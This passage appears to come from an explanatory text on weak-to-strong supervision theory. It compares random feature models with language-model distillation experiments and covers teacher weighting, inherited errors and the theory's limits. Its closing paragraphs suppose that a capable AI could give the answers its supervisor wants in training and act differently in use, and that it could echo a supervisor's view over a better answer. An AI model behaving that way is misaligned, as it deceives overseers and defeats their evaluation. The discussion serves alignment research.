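$$L_S=L_T+h\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{c},$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of student and teacher, $N_S$ is the student's size and $D_S$ the number of tokens. The factor $h$ depends on both models, and it and all the constants are positive. The student's predicted cross-entropy is therefore always above the teacher's, and it approaches the teacher's from above as the data grow. The larger students approached it from below. The law fits the measurements to within about 1%, which suggests that the gains were small. The evidence for the reversal is in the measured curves.

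### Does the student's error follow a power law?

In random feature networks, the student's error is roughly the teacher's error raised to a power between 1 and 2. None of the language-model experiments described here tests this relation directly. Burns and colleagues report accuracy, and the theory does not predict a power law for accuracy.

Their PGRs allow a rough comparison. If the student's error is the square of the teacher's and the ceiling error is negligible, the PGR equals one minus the teacher's error, so it should rise as teachers improve. It did rise with teacher size on the language tasks and in chess.

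The theory is compatible with the falling PGR for larger students in chess. Once a random feature student is wide enough, further width hardly changes its error, while the same model trained on true labels may continue to improve, so PGR can fall. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's error stays at 0.3. If the error of the model trained on true labels falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The nearly flat accuracy curves in chess with the smallest teachers fit this pattern.

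A direct test could use students like those of Busbridge and colleagues. For each teacher, one would find the lowest cross-entropy that a much larger student reaches with any amount of data. Text is partly unpredictable, so one would then subtract the part that no model can remove from both the student's and the teacher's cross-entropy, and compare the remainders. Without early stopping, the exponent is already known to be 1, because the student ends up with the teacher's cross-entropy.

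### Can students recover what the teacher cannot represent?

A random feature student cannot learn parts of the target that are missing from its labels and unrelated to anything in them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* and the example of a pretrained student have already shown two ways around this limit. A correlation in the data can reveal the missing part, or the student can learn it during pretraining.

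Language models seem to go beyond their teachers in the second way. When a PGR comes close to 1, the student does almost as well as if it had trained on true labels, and much of the information must have come from the student. Burns and colleagues worried that their students had an unfair advantage because pretraining text contains many human answers to similar questions, so they also ran a test with images. The teacher was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the students had learned from images without class labels. These students also did much better than their teacher.

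The limit should reappear where the student lacks the relevant knowledge, and there are signs that it does. The second-best method of Wen, Qiu and colleagues relies heavily on the student's predictions before training. These predictions were much worse for code than for mathematics, and the method failed on code. The researchers give a similar reason for the failure on Claude Sonnet 4, saying that the student's initial preferences between two answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that their way of asking for these preferences was too simple, so the student may have had the knowledge.

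*Trust Functions* uses the teacher's internal activations to predict which labels are correct, and filters out the rest. Removing wrong labels prevents the student from copying them, but it does not add anything the teacher left out.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai show that the most accurate teacher available is not always the best choice, because the student copies only the mistakes it can represent.

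A less accurate teacher can produce a better student. Suppose the student can represent the target and trains to convergence on unlimited labels from its teacher. If teacher A has a squared error of 5, of which 4 lies outside the functions the student can form, its student has an error of 1. If teacher B has a squared error of 3, all of it within those functions, its student has an error of 3. In an example by Li and Cai, the teachers have the same average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

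The same holds for mixtures. If the labels are a weighted average of several teachers' predictions, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, the student's error is

$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}=A+\Big\|\sum_j w_j\,Pe_j\Big\|^2 ,$$

where $e_j$ is the error function of teacher $j$, $P$ keeps the part that the student can represent, and $A$ is the student's error after training on true labels. The best weights for the student can differ greatly from those that make the averaged labels most accurate.

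However, the $e_j$ depend on the unknown target. In the earlier example with coin flips, one teacher computed $2u+z+v$ and the target was either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its negative. If we add a second teacher that computes $-2u+z-v$, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 for the first target and the reverse for the second. The teachers' predictions are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from unlabeled data which weights are best, however much of it we have.

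A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose how to weight the teachers. With $m$ teachers, there are at most $m-1$ unknown numbers to estimate, however complex the student is. Li and Cai prove that the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most $(m-1)v^2/n$ for $n$ true labels, where $v^2$ bounds the mean square of the labels at any input. For five teachers, 400 labels and $v^2=1$, the bound is 0.01.

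In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, a teacher's size and amount of training affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. This seems to contradict the random feature results, but all their teachers had similar designs and trained on text from the same source, so their mistakes probably had a similar structure. Teachers with different training could differ more in what a student inherits from them. Even in these experiments, the most accurate teacher was not always the best one, since improving the teacher beyond a certain point made a small student worse.

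Li and Cai's results cover squared error and linear students, including those whose training stops at a fixed time. Their experiments are all synthetic. In one of them, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they did. The correlation for real language models is unknown.

### What the random feature model leaves out

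The most important thing random feature models leave out may be systematic human error. In these models, the teacher's mistakes lie mostly in directions that the student learns slowly. But people share misconceptions, and a model trained on human text may learn those very easily. If the student learns a misconception ten times as fast as the truth, it will have copied 99.9% of the misconception by the time it has learned half of the truth. Early stopping then makes matters worse. A second supervisor with the same misconception doesn't help either, because disagreement between supervisors exposes only the mistakes they don't share.

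Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about their own experiments. Their students had no special ability to predict the mistakes of small language models, but future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a system could learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give, even when it could give a better one.

The random feature model also outputs a single number. Most of the language-model experiments come close to this, since the student chooses between two answers. An assistant writes long texts, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A small mistake can therefore lead it to inputs that the teacher never labeled. Busbridge and colleagues train on text, but their students predict the next token of existing text.

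Even without generated text, the inputs in use may differ from those in training, whereas the theory measures errors on the training distribution. In the earlier example with two inputs, the teacher computed $0.8x_1+0.8x_2$ and the early-stopped student about $0.76x_1+0.42x_2$. The student had half the teacher's error against the target $x_1$. If $x_2$ is always zero in use, the student does worse than the teacher, with an error of 0.058 against 0.04. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested their students on questions from other sources, but found that methods exploiting accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data passed these tests too.

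Finally, a random feature student has no goals. Its labels, kernel and stopping time determine the function it computes, and that function is the same during training and afterwards. A capable AI system might recognize that it is in training and give the answers its supervisor wants, then act differently in use. The theory does not model this behavior, and a low error on the supervisor's questions would not rule it out. Burns and colleagues' experiments do not cover it either. They measured how accurately a reward model predicts human preferences, but left out the next step, training a system to obtain high scores from that reward model.
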